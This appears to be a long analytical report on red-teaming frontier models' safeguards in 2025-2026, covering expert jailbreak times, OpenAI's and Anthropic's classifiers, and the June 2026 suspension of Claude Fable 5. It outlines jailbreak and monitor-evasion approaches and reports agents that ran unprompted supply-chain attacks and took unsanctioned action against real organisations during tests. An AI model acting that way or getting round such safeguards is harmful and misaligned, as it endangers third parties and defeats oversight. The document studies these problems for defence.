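The institute published three more comparisons of expert time, for which it applied its full standard for a universal jailbreak, including the accuracy of the answers. For Model A and Model B it had charted only how often the model complied, and it warned that compliance does not show whether an answer is accurate or usable by a novice. Times from the two charts are therefore only roughly comparable.

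| What the institute compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different providers, on biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, on non-biological and on biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The ratios in the last column come from dividing the times. The institute's chart labels all three gaps as more than tenfold "across providers", which fits only the first row and understates the second by a factor of three. Five hours appears in every row, and the institute doesn't say whether it is one model's result used three times. If it is, all three rows describe the same well-defended system, and the table doesn't show that several companies had reached that level.

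The comparison of providers is the best check on the forty-fold claim, because it covers recent models and the same category of misuse. An expert needed 30 minutes to break the weaker of the two models, three times the ten minutes needed for Model A. Safeguards against biological misuse had therefore improved threefold or forty-fold by late 2025, depending on which company's recent model one picks. The institute found that basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

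Davies attributed the gap in the table's second row to companies' decision to protect a small subset of requests. A developer can add a monitoring model that checks only for biological content, which leaves requests on other topics with little protection beyond refusal training. Protection was also uneven within a category, since some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

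Developers have reasons to start with biology. A successful jailbreak there could do severe harm. The AI Security Institute found that people without a scientific background who used frontier models to plan the recovery of a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan as a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Biology is also easier to defend than many other subjects. The institute points out that a developer can block a kind of request without annoying many customers if it has few innocent uses. Hacking is harder to defend against, because a security engineer looking for a flaw in their own company's software may ask the same questions as a criminal.

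That leaves a growing gap in protection. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, which are meant for people with about a year of experience. By late 2025 they completed half. The institute doesn't say which subjects it counted as non-biological, so the ten-minute figure may not apply to requests for help with hacking. But nothing in the Trends Report suggests that safeguards against such requests had kept up with the models' abilities.

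### Effort or capability

The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards "appears to be determined mostly by" the effort and resources that developers put into building, testing and deploying them. It found no strong evidence that smarter models understand a situation well enough to refuse anything harmful. Davies recalled that some people expected this when he entered the field.

The institute cites as evidence the weak correlation between capability and robustness in its 2025 competition with Gray Swan. This is the least convincing part of its case, because the competition covered few models and did not test biological safeguards.

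The model that took ten minutes on one kind of request and five hours on another is better evidence. Its general capability is the same in both cases, so the gap must come from something specific to biology. The obvious explanation is that the developer chose to protect that subject and that biology is easier to protect. The gap between providers suggests the same, assuming the two recent frontier models were about equally capable, though the institute gives no scores for them.

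A more capable model can make a system easier to attack. If a developer improves its main model but leaves a weaker model to monitor it, an attacker may be able to communicate with the main model in ways the monitor can't understand. A company that upgrades its product without upgrading its defences may therefore release a model that is more useful to an attacker and less well guarded than the one it replaced.

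The claim about investment also has a weakness, because nobody outside the companies has measured the investment. The institute works closely with developers and has probably seen which ones have large safeguards teams, but it published no staff numbers or budgets. Without them, people may reason in a circle, inferring that a company invested heavily because its model was hard to break.

Capability and effort are also hard to separate. A classifier is a model, so a company with better models can build better classifiers. OpenAI's training method relies on the model's ability to reason about rules. Capability may do little by itself but make each hour of safety work more productive. The competition could not have detected this because it did not measure how much work each developer had done.

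Despite these doubts, the institute's explanation fits its results better than the hope that better models will protect themselves. It also makes responsibility clearer, because if effort makes most of the difference, a model that an expert can break in 30 minutes reflects its developer's choices, including which products get the most advanced safeguards. A competitor's model that lasted five hours had shown that stronger protection was possible.

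### The adaptation buffer

The institute gives a reason for developers to spend money making a few systems last for hours, even if every system can be broken and some take only minutes. Its argument begins with the cost of building a model with any given ability, which has fallen quickly as algorithms and computing have improved. An ability that only two or three companies can offer this year will later be within reach of many developers, and some of them will not bother with safeguards. A policy of protecting every capable system therefore cannot work for long.

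Strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can still delay the point at which anyone can cheaply and easily misuse a dangerous ability. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It starts when defenders know about an ability, or can see it coming, and ends when malicious users can put it to practical use. The term comes from Helen Toner, a policy researcher, who argued in a 2025 essay that non-proliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse. During the buffer, useful applications can spread, governments can improve their rules, and society can prepare. The institute accepts that the defences will reduce misuse without eliminating it.

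One company's safeguards provide this buffer only until attackers can get the same ability from a less protected system. An attacker who fails with a model that takes five hours to break can switch to one that takes 30 minutes. The gap between companies had not closed by the following summer. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reported that the cost of breaking safeguards differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

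Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on closed models can delay misuse. The Trends Report relied on outside estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, but in July 2026 UK AISI published its own measurement for hacking skills. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The longest delay that safeguards on closed models could provide for hacking had therefore shrunk by about a third, to roughly half a year.

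The buffer for biology may be longer, because developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on this method in open-weight protein models, which are trained on biological data and are a different kind of system from chatbots. Filtering removed the targeted abilities with little damage to others, but a determined person might be able to restore the removed abilities through further training.

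The protection the buffer gives also depends on the attacker's skill. It barely slows an expert who can break a system in a working day. It mainly holds back people who can't find a jailbreak themselves, and only as long as the people who find jailbreaks don't publish them. The public attack on Model A removed that protection for everyone at once. A developer can restore most of it by finding and closing a published jailbreak within days, and this is a stronger reason for fast repairs than any increase in the expert hours needed to break the system.

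Defenders also have to use the extra time that stronger safeguards give them. In late 2026, for example, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network that it had expected no model released that year to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. The tested version lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

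The buffer is supposed to let defenders learn what a model can do while its developer is still restricting that ability for ordinary users, as they did here. They then have until attackers get past the restrictions, or until someone releases a comparable model without them, to protect their systems. Replacing old computer systems in a large organisation can easily take more than six months. Engadget added that some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services had already been down for days after an AI-powered hack.

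## Government tests of safeguards in 2026

In 2025 the British and American institutes focused most of their safeguard work on biology, because OpenAI and Anthropic defended that area most heavily. By 2026 the concern had widened to hacking, the subject of UK AISI's public findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Models had become much more dangerous in this area, and developers find hacking misuse much harder to block.

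### When the model can do the work itself

A chatbot that helps somebody make a pathogen only gives advice. The person still has to get the materials and do the laboratory work, and many would fail. An AI agent that helps with hacking can run the commands, read the error messages and try again, so a jailbroken agent can do work for the attacker as well as give advice.

In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on UK AISI's hardest set of separate hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Only months earlier, the best models had managed half of the institute's apprentice-level tasks. In two of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no defenders or security monitoring, so the result shows a danger to badly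 protected networks but not how the model would fare against well-protected ones.

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities on a scale that includes the levels High and Critical. It first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026 and rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from a general instruction.

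Before Astra, OpenAI was less worried about attacks on the best-defended targets. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, describes three catastrophes the company wants to prevent: an intrusion into industrial control systems, an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar raid on international banking. OpenAI judged that shortages of skill, money and staff still kept attackers from carrying out any of the three. The nearer threat, in its view, was small groups of moderate skill attacking many poorly defended targets at once.

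OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious hacking operation takes an agent dozens to hundreds of steps. The company argues that if the attacker needed a separate jailbreak for each step, the effort required would rise exponentially with the number of steps. That is true only if a single block ends the whole operation. In that case, if each step has a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and the attacker needs about 170 runs for each success. If the attacker could instead retry just the blocked step, 100 steps would take about 105 tries. The exponential increase therefore comes from ending sessions and closing accounts, and a classifier that only refuses individual messages adds little to it.

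### Telling a defender from an attacker

OpenAI lets any user of GPT-5.6 ask for security lessons, help with debugging, or help looking for flaws in code while a person directs the work. It forbids building advanced malware for indiscriminate use and running long autonomous operations that find and exploit flaws in other people's live systems. The distinction depends largely on who owns the target and whether they agreed to the test. A request may omit both facts, and the code may be the same in both cases.

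Biology is easier in this respect, and OpenAI's measurements of its monitor fit that. On sets of deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological content and 80.6% of the high-risk hacking content. The two sets contained different examples, so part of the gap may be due to the hacking set being harder.

OpenAI estimates that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It concedes that this broader blocking also hinders harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The tenfold figure measures how much the safeguards stop in ordinary use and does not show how long a skilled person would need to get around them.

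The figures for Astra show most clearly how much help legitimate users lose to safeguards. Defenders often want a proof of concept, a small program that shows a flaw is real, so that they know which flaws to repair first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defenders whose identity OpenAI has checked. For authorised attack exercises, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. An honest security engineer without special access has therefore lost nearly all of this help. The loss in biology seems much smaller, since Astra still answered 95.3% of the harmless requests in an outside test, although those requests were probably less similar to forbidden ones than an exploit is to an attack.

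Under Daybreak Blue, whether a request is allowed depends partly on who the user is. This is sensible, because the text of a request can't always settle whether to allow it. But it also gives attackers a reason to steal trusted users' accounts, and OpenAI lists compromised accounts among its threats. Someone who steals a verified defender's account needs no jailbreak for the work the programme allows, and a red team that attacks only the model and its classifiers would miss this weakness.

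### Six hours for GPT-5.5

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April, and UK AISI reported on the model around the end of April. UK AISI's testers had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had identified for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks.

This finding is more serious than a jailbreak that draws out a few forbidden answers, because the method had to keep working through agent tasks, in which the model used tools and reported back. OpenAI chose the requests, which represented what it wanted to stop, so it could hardly object that they were easy or trivial. This also limits the result a little, because a jailbreak that covers one company's list may not cover every kind of attack a criminal would want.

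OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final version stopped the attack, because the version it would have tested had a configuration fault. Outside testing had shown that an earlier version of the safeguards could be broken in six hours, but outsiders had no evidence on whether the version customers were using in GPT-5.5 was any stronger. In 2025, OpenAI had also published its account of ChatGPT Agent before the institute could check the final fixes.

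One such fault is easy to forgive, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI caused it deliberately. But when a company releases a model on a fixed date, the last test gets the least time, and only that test covers the version customers get. Retesting the released product a week later would have taken little effort. AISI's list of posts up to late October has no separate entry for a retest, though the institute may have done one privately as part of its work on the next model.

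GPT-5.5 was already generally available, while Anthropic was restricting its similarly capable Claude Mythos Preview to a small group. The jailbreak seems a better argument for Anthropic's caution than against it. If a skilled team can remove a model's restrictions in one working day, limiting who may use the model is one of the few protections left. The Decoder, however, took the test as a sign that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution.

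### A universal jailbreak in every round

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, weeks after a reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI called the new safeguards its most robust yet. On the two larger models, Sol and Terra, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a second check determines whether to block it. A fast model and a slower one also scan every conversation, as with ChatGPT Agent, but they now look for hacking as well as biology.

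Before the release, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. It then tested the best attack on CyberGym, a collection of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and after further repairs on none.

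The first pair of figures is bad news for defenders because the jailbreak barely reduced GPT-5.6's performance, whereas the jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's older classifiers made the assistant much worse. The fall from 10% to zero is encouraging, but it applies only to one attack, which OpenAI's engineers had studied before they made the repairs.

UK AISI meanwhile attacked the system by hand and with its own tools over several rounds. OpenAI gave it the exact wording of the policy, the reasoning of the safety monitor, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker would have none of this. OpenAI reports these results in the system card:

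- The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round up to the release.
- Some of them let the model complete long agent tasks, such as discovering flaws and developing exploits.
- The testers "often" developed them "within hours".
- The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public hacking benchmarks.

OpenAI does not give the number of rounds, jailbreaks or hours. "Often" implies that some jailbreaks took longer, and outsiders cannot tell whether "hours" means two or twelve. The phrase also omits how much the testers already knew. They had jailbroken GPT-5.5 in the spring, and they learned more about the same system with each round on GPT-5.6. An equally skilled outsider starting with an ordinary account would almost certainly have needed longer.

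It is also unclear whether OpenAI fully fixed the jailbreaks that UK AISI found. Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June, and OpenAI states that it had mitigated all of their findings before launch. For UK AISI's findings, it says only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported". The weaker wording may mean nothing, or it may mean that some fixes were incomplete or that nobody had retested them by 9 July.

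UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. This forecast matters more than the state of any single fix because it implies that the repairs blocked particular attacks but left the underlying weakness in place. The results support this. If each repair had blocked a whole family of attacks, the testers should eventually have failed in some round, or at least taken much longer, and OpenAI, which would have had every reason to mention such a round, reported none. Anthropic had restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak in 2025 to address the underlying weakness as well as the particular attack.

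OpenAI could fairly argue that its safeguards do not have to withstand a team that can read the monitor's reasoning. The company aims to make it hard for real attackers to find a way through, and their attempts would also trigger flags that can lead to suspension or a ban. The published account omits how many flags UK AISI's attempts triggered and whether bans would have stopped its testers before they succeeded. OpenAI mentioned the many flags in its 2025 account of the biological safeguards, so their absence from the GPT-5.6 account is at least a reason to ask about them.

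### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

GPT-6 Astra followed two months later, with better results and, as far as OpenAI's account shows, less government testing. OpenAI again hired four private red-teaming organisations, and this time none found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to get the model to do things OpenAI's policies forbid without much loss of ability, which the testers measured with a set of exploit-writing tasks called ExploitBench.

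The blank result probably reflects some real improvement. Astra is the first model for which OpenAI put much of its effort into making the model itself refuse under attack. GPT-5.6 relied more on the surrounding classifiers. In OpenAI's test with attacks written by other AI models, Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe biological requests, the refusal rates were 98.2% and 10.3%. Those gaps exaggerate the progress because the attackers had built their prompts to beat earlier models. OpenAI reduced the problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training.

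The four teams' failure is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI doesn't publish how long they worked. The teams were told which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they could read the monitor's reasoning, as the testers of GPT-5.6 could. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and it then mitigated them. Private testers have also missed things before that government testers found, as FAR.AI did with ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

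OpenAI reports no new round of UK AISI testing in the safeguards chapter of the Astra card. The institute's contributions to the card cover whether the model behaves as intended and whether people can follow its reasoning. UK AISI may have attacked the safeguards without either side publishing the result, but the public has no government finding on them comparable to the one for GPT-5.6. That gap is uncomfortable because Astra is the first model OpenAI rated Critical.

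SecureBio, an outside biosecurity non-profit, tested the model's biology safeguards by sending it both requests it should refuse and harmless ones.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests SecureBio marked for refusal | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered, of harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

The share of forbidden requests that got through fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from refusing more requests overall, rather than from better distinguishing forbidden requests from harmless ones. OpenAI's description mentions no jailbreaks, so the result concerns which requests the safeguards cover, not how well they hold up under attack. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also noted that the answers that get through vary considerably in risk, so the remaining 17.1% would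 not necessarily help someone build a weapon.

Gray Swan ran a third outside test, which measured hijacking through hidden instructions. It replayed 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions and estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models faced the same attacks, but OpenAI may have trained Astra on some of them, and new attacks would probably succeed more often.

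Progress on one model's safeguards did not automatically carry over to the next model. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November and again rated its new models Critical for hacking. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's admission that jailbreak resistance had worsened and that it had responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. He thought this only partly solved the problem. Stricter refusal rules make a model decline more undisguised requests, but an attacker who can disguise a request may still get an answer.

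### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Some of the most widely reported British tests of 2026 measured what models can do, not how well their safeguards work. UK AISI often asks a developer to disable safeguards for such tests, because a refusal would hide the model's capabilities. The results estimate what an attacker would gain from a perfect jailbreak, while a safeguard test estimates how hard that jailbreak is to get. Press reports rarely distinguish the two kinds of test, and their numbers can look alike.

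UK AISI's "Zero Energy" test measured how well models could attack a simulated company network, not how well their safeguards worked. UK AISI spent five months building the network and did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every attempt. Its fastest successful attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and a typical one took about 15 hours, according to Engadget. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The five-hour figure is easy to confuse with the six hours in which UK AISI "cracked" GPT-5.5, which is the time people needed to defeat that model's safeguards.

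UK AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect public use. The Jakarta Post adds that no human defenders were protecting the network, but that UK AISI still considers its findings a lower bound on the models' abilities. Both caveats can be right, because a defended network would be harder to break into, while a better-equipped model might do more.

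Zero Energy did not test safeguards, but its results bear on how much harm a jailbreak could cause. The universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 could not have given anyone the ability to break into this network, because Sol lacked that ability even without safeguards. An equally effective jailbreak of Astra could give someone that ability. If jailbreaking had taken experts the same amount of time in July and September, a jailbreak in September could still have led to much greater harm, so safeguards would have needed to improve just to keep the risk from rising.

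Another test examined what a model does without being asked. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. A supply-chain attack like this plants something harmful in software that other people will install. According to AISI, Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody had told Astra to do it, so there was no malicious request for a safeguard to refuse, and the 29.2% is not an attack success rate in the sense used for jailbreaks. The result is relevant to a different safeguard, the monitor that OpenAI added to Astra to watch for unauthorised actions and pause the work.

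The first joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, also measured hacking ability and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models. Hacking ability is more useful to measure than safeguards for such a model, because any user can remove its safeguards.

Testing models without safeguards carries risks. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. OpenAI wrote that its models had reached the public internet during outside tests because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and that AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers to measure the models' underlying ability. The institute has since tightened its security. If this makes realistic tests slower or less frequent, outsiders will know less about what a model could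 do once jailbroken.

### Whether the times rose or fell

| Model | Outside testers | Result for hacking | Time published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | UK AISI | A universal jailbreak covering every request in the test | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | UK AISI | Universal jailbreaks in every round | "often" within hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Four private teams | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | None |

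These entries cannot show whether expert time rose or fell during 2026. The first gives one time for one jailbreak. The second loosely describes several and comes from a team with unusually good access. The Decoder doesn't say how much inside information the institute had when it attacked GPT-5.5. The third comes from other testers, who worked to a different standard.

An exact figure for GPT-5.6 would not have helped much. Suppose UK AISI had reported four hours. Under the simple model of luck applied earlier to the forty-fold claim, there is about an 80% chance that two equally strong systems would show a gap at least as large as that between four hours and six. A difference of an hour or two between single tests could therefore easily be chance, even before adjusting for access and experience.

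The results do support the rougher conclusion that UK AISI's experts needed hours to get past the safeguards in both the spring and the summer. There is no sign that the summer's stronger safeguards raised this to days. The experts had needed a similar amount of time, seven hours, for the best-defended system on biological misuse in 2025. The change from seven hours to six should not be read as a decline, because the tests covered different subjects.

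Safeguards against hacking may have improved. In late 2025, one model had lasted only ten minutes on non-biological subjects, which UK AISI never specified. If hacking was one of them, safeguards against it would have gone from lasting minutes to lasting hours within a few months, as developers gave it some of the protection they had previously kept for biology. This explanation fits what OpenAI was doing at the time, since it had begun to treat its models as High for hacking only in February. It remains a guess, because the two results come from different models and possibly from different companies.

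Comparisons will stay this loose until testers agree on what to report. OpenAI wrote in its September post that it was working with others in the industry on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Such a system would rate how serious each jailbreak is, but to track the effort over time, readers would also need to know the hours spent on each one, the access the testers had, and the results of retesting the fix on the version customers use.

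## The reported jailbreak behind the suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In June 2026 the US government responded to a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by restricting who could use the model, and Anthropic took it offline three days after its release. When outside testers found jailbreaks in 2025, developers had patched or redesigned their safeguards while the models stayed on sale.

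### The release of 9 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on the same day. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 was available to everyone. If its classifiers flagged a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

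A jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore expose much stronger hacking abilities than a jailbreak of its competitors. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos 5 reached 78% of the milestones without safeguards, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8 and 34% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

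### What testers had found before the release

Anthropic gave most of its testers a set of realistic hacking tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than to the model's lack of skill. Participants in the public bounty and most of the private companies attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

| Testers | Work reported | Result |
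|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer agent tasks |
| Gray Swan, public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Gray Swan, private bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more on an automated one | A working exploit for a Firefox flaw, but no universal jailbreak |
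| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | None |
| ALICE | Not published | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
| An unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with single harmful requests |

No tester found a universal jailbreak. UK AISI came closest and was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Its attack could not yet reliably get the model through a complete long task, but UK AISI was changing the attack in a way it thought might succeed. The unnamed partner's result of zero is consistent with UK AISI's quick success because the partner used only public attacks, while UK AISI developed its own.

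The bounty's 1,000 hours averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, so most attempts must have been quick, and the testing was less thorough than it sounds. Participants could not automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back, and it completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

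Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone. Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The hacker's claim was different from the one that alarmed the government.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's role drew scrutiny because it is both Anthropic's largest investor and a competitor.

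At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the directive as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

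Accounts of the hours before the order conflict. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding. An unnamed source told Politico that the government may have asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Another unnamed source, described as familiar with Anthropic, told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a security threat.

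David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, contradicted the last point on X. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". IBTimes UK also reports that Amodei argued in several calls with officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. If those calls came before the order, Anthropic knew the government was worried, though it may not have known what the government would do.

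### The dispute over severity

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic thought that withdrawing a model over such a finding would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to every developer.

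On 30 June Anthropic published the results of its own checks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about Amazon's method in general, because the same prompts might have led Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model could. A request to repair code looks the same whether the flaw is trivial or very hard to find. Anthropic's classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity and might have stopped it from finding such flaws, but the company published no test of Amazon's method on harder code.

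Sacks based his argument on the source of the jailbreak report, "a highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, and on Amodei's refusal to act. He thought Anthropic's dismissal of the finding was inconsistent with its claim to be a safety company. His argument did not settle the point in dispute, which was how much the jailbreak could do, and CNAS still considered its severity contested in late June.

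The government had also left GPT-5.5 on sale after UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for it in April. Judged only by the type of jailbreak, GPT-5.5 was the worse case. The order makes more sense if officials were worried about the model behind the safeguards, since the one behind Fable 5's was far better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks most or all hacking tasks, narrow if it unblocks only one specific behaviour, and minor if it gets the model to do something that the classifiers block only as a precaution. The classifiers have a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that they block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

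Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. That may be right for Amazon's finding. UK AISI's finding is harder to class as minor, because its jailbreak drew out answers to offensive hacking questions and sometimes several steps of malicious work by an agent.

Expert time cannot be used to rank a narrow jailbreak against a universal one. Suppose a tester finds a bypass for one task in ten minutes and a universal jailbreak for the same model in six hours. Judged by expert time, the bypass is the worse failure, and an attacker with a single task would prefer it. But if each new task needs another ten-minute bypass, the universal jailbreak takes less total time once the attacker has more than 36 tasks. There may also be no quick bypass for the most dangerous tasks, even if the attacker finds many for easy ones. Expert time also doesn't measure how much the attacker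 gains. A bypass that exposes an old bug could take as long to find as one that exposes an unknown flaw in a banking system.

Even when the same team tests two models, the times it takes to break their safeguards may not be comparable. UK AISI warned that its hours on Fable 5 did not measure how robust the safeguards were, because its testing period was short and it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. Comparing "a few hours" for Fable 5 with six hours for GPT-5.5 would be particularly misleading, since the Fable 5 attack got answers to single questions, while the GPT-5.5 attack also worked on multi-step agent tasks.

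### The new classifier and the return to service

On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after withdrawing it.

In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It did not publish how many attempts or variations it tried. The figure covers only that technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would handle others. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic did not say how much more often.

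CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the company under test, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view accurately, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had failed to stop Amazon's method, which supports Anthropic's claim that the gap was small.

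### Government-requested staging

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for a "small group of trusted partners". According to *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the US government had asked OpenAI to delay the wider release, reportedly because of similar concerns about hacking. OpenAI complied but said that this government access process should not become the long-term default. It released the model generally in July, although UK AISI, which had inside access, had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. The government thus allowed the release of a model with a worse test record than Fable 5, weeks after stopping Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak.

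Anthropic committed to making this arrangement more regular. For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, assign staff to help the evaluators, and notify officials of significant jailbreaks. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly recorded a similar agreement on future releases.

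The Financial Times reported that the White House was speeding up work on a systematic way to approve models, and suggested that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would be crucial in setting and monitoring the standards. CNAS recommended that the two agencies go further by meeting developers every month, collecting reports of new jailbreaks, reproducing each attack, testing it on other companies' models and then judging its severity. Such a process could have settled in June whether Amazon's method gave an attacker anything new. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this went into the White House's unpublished framework of August.

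### A shared scale for severity

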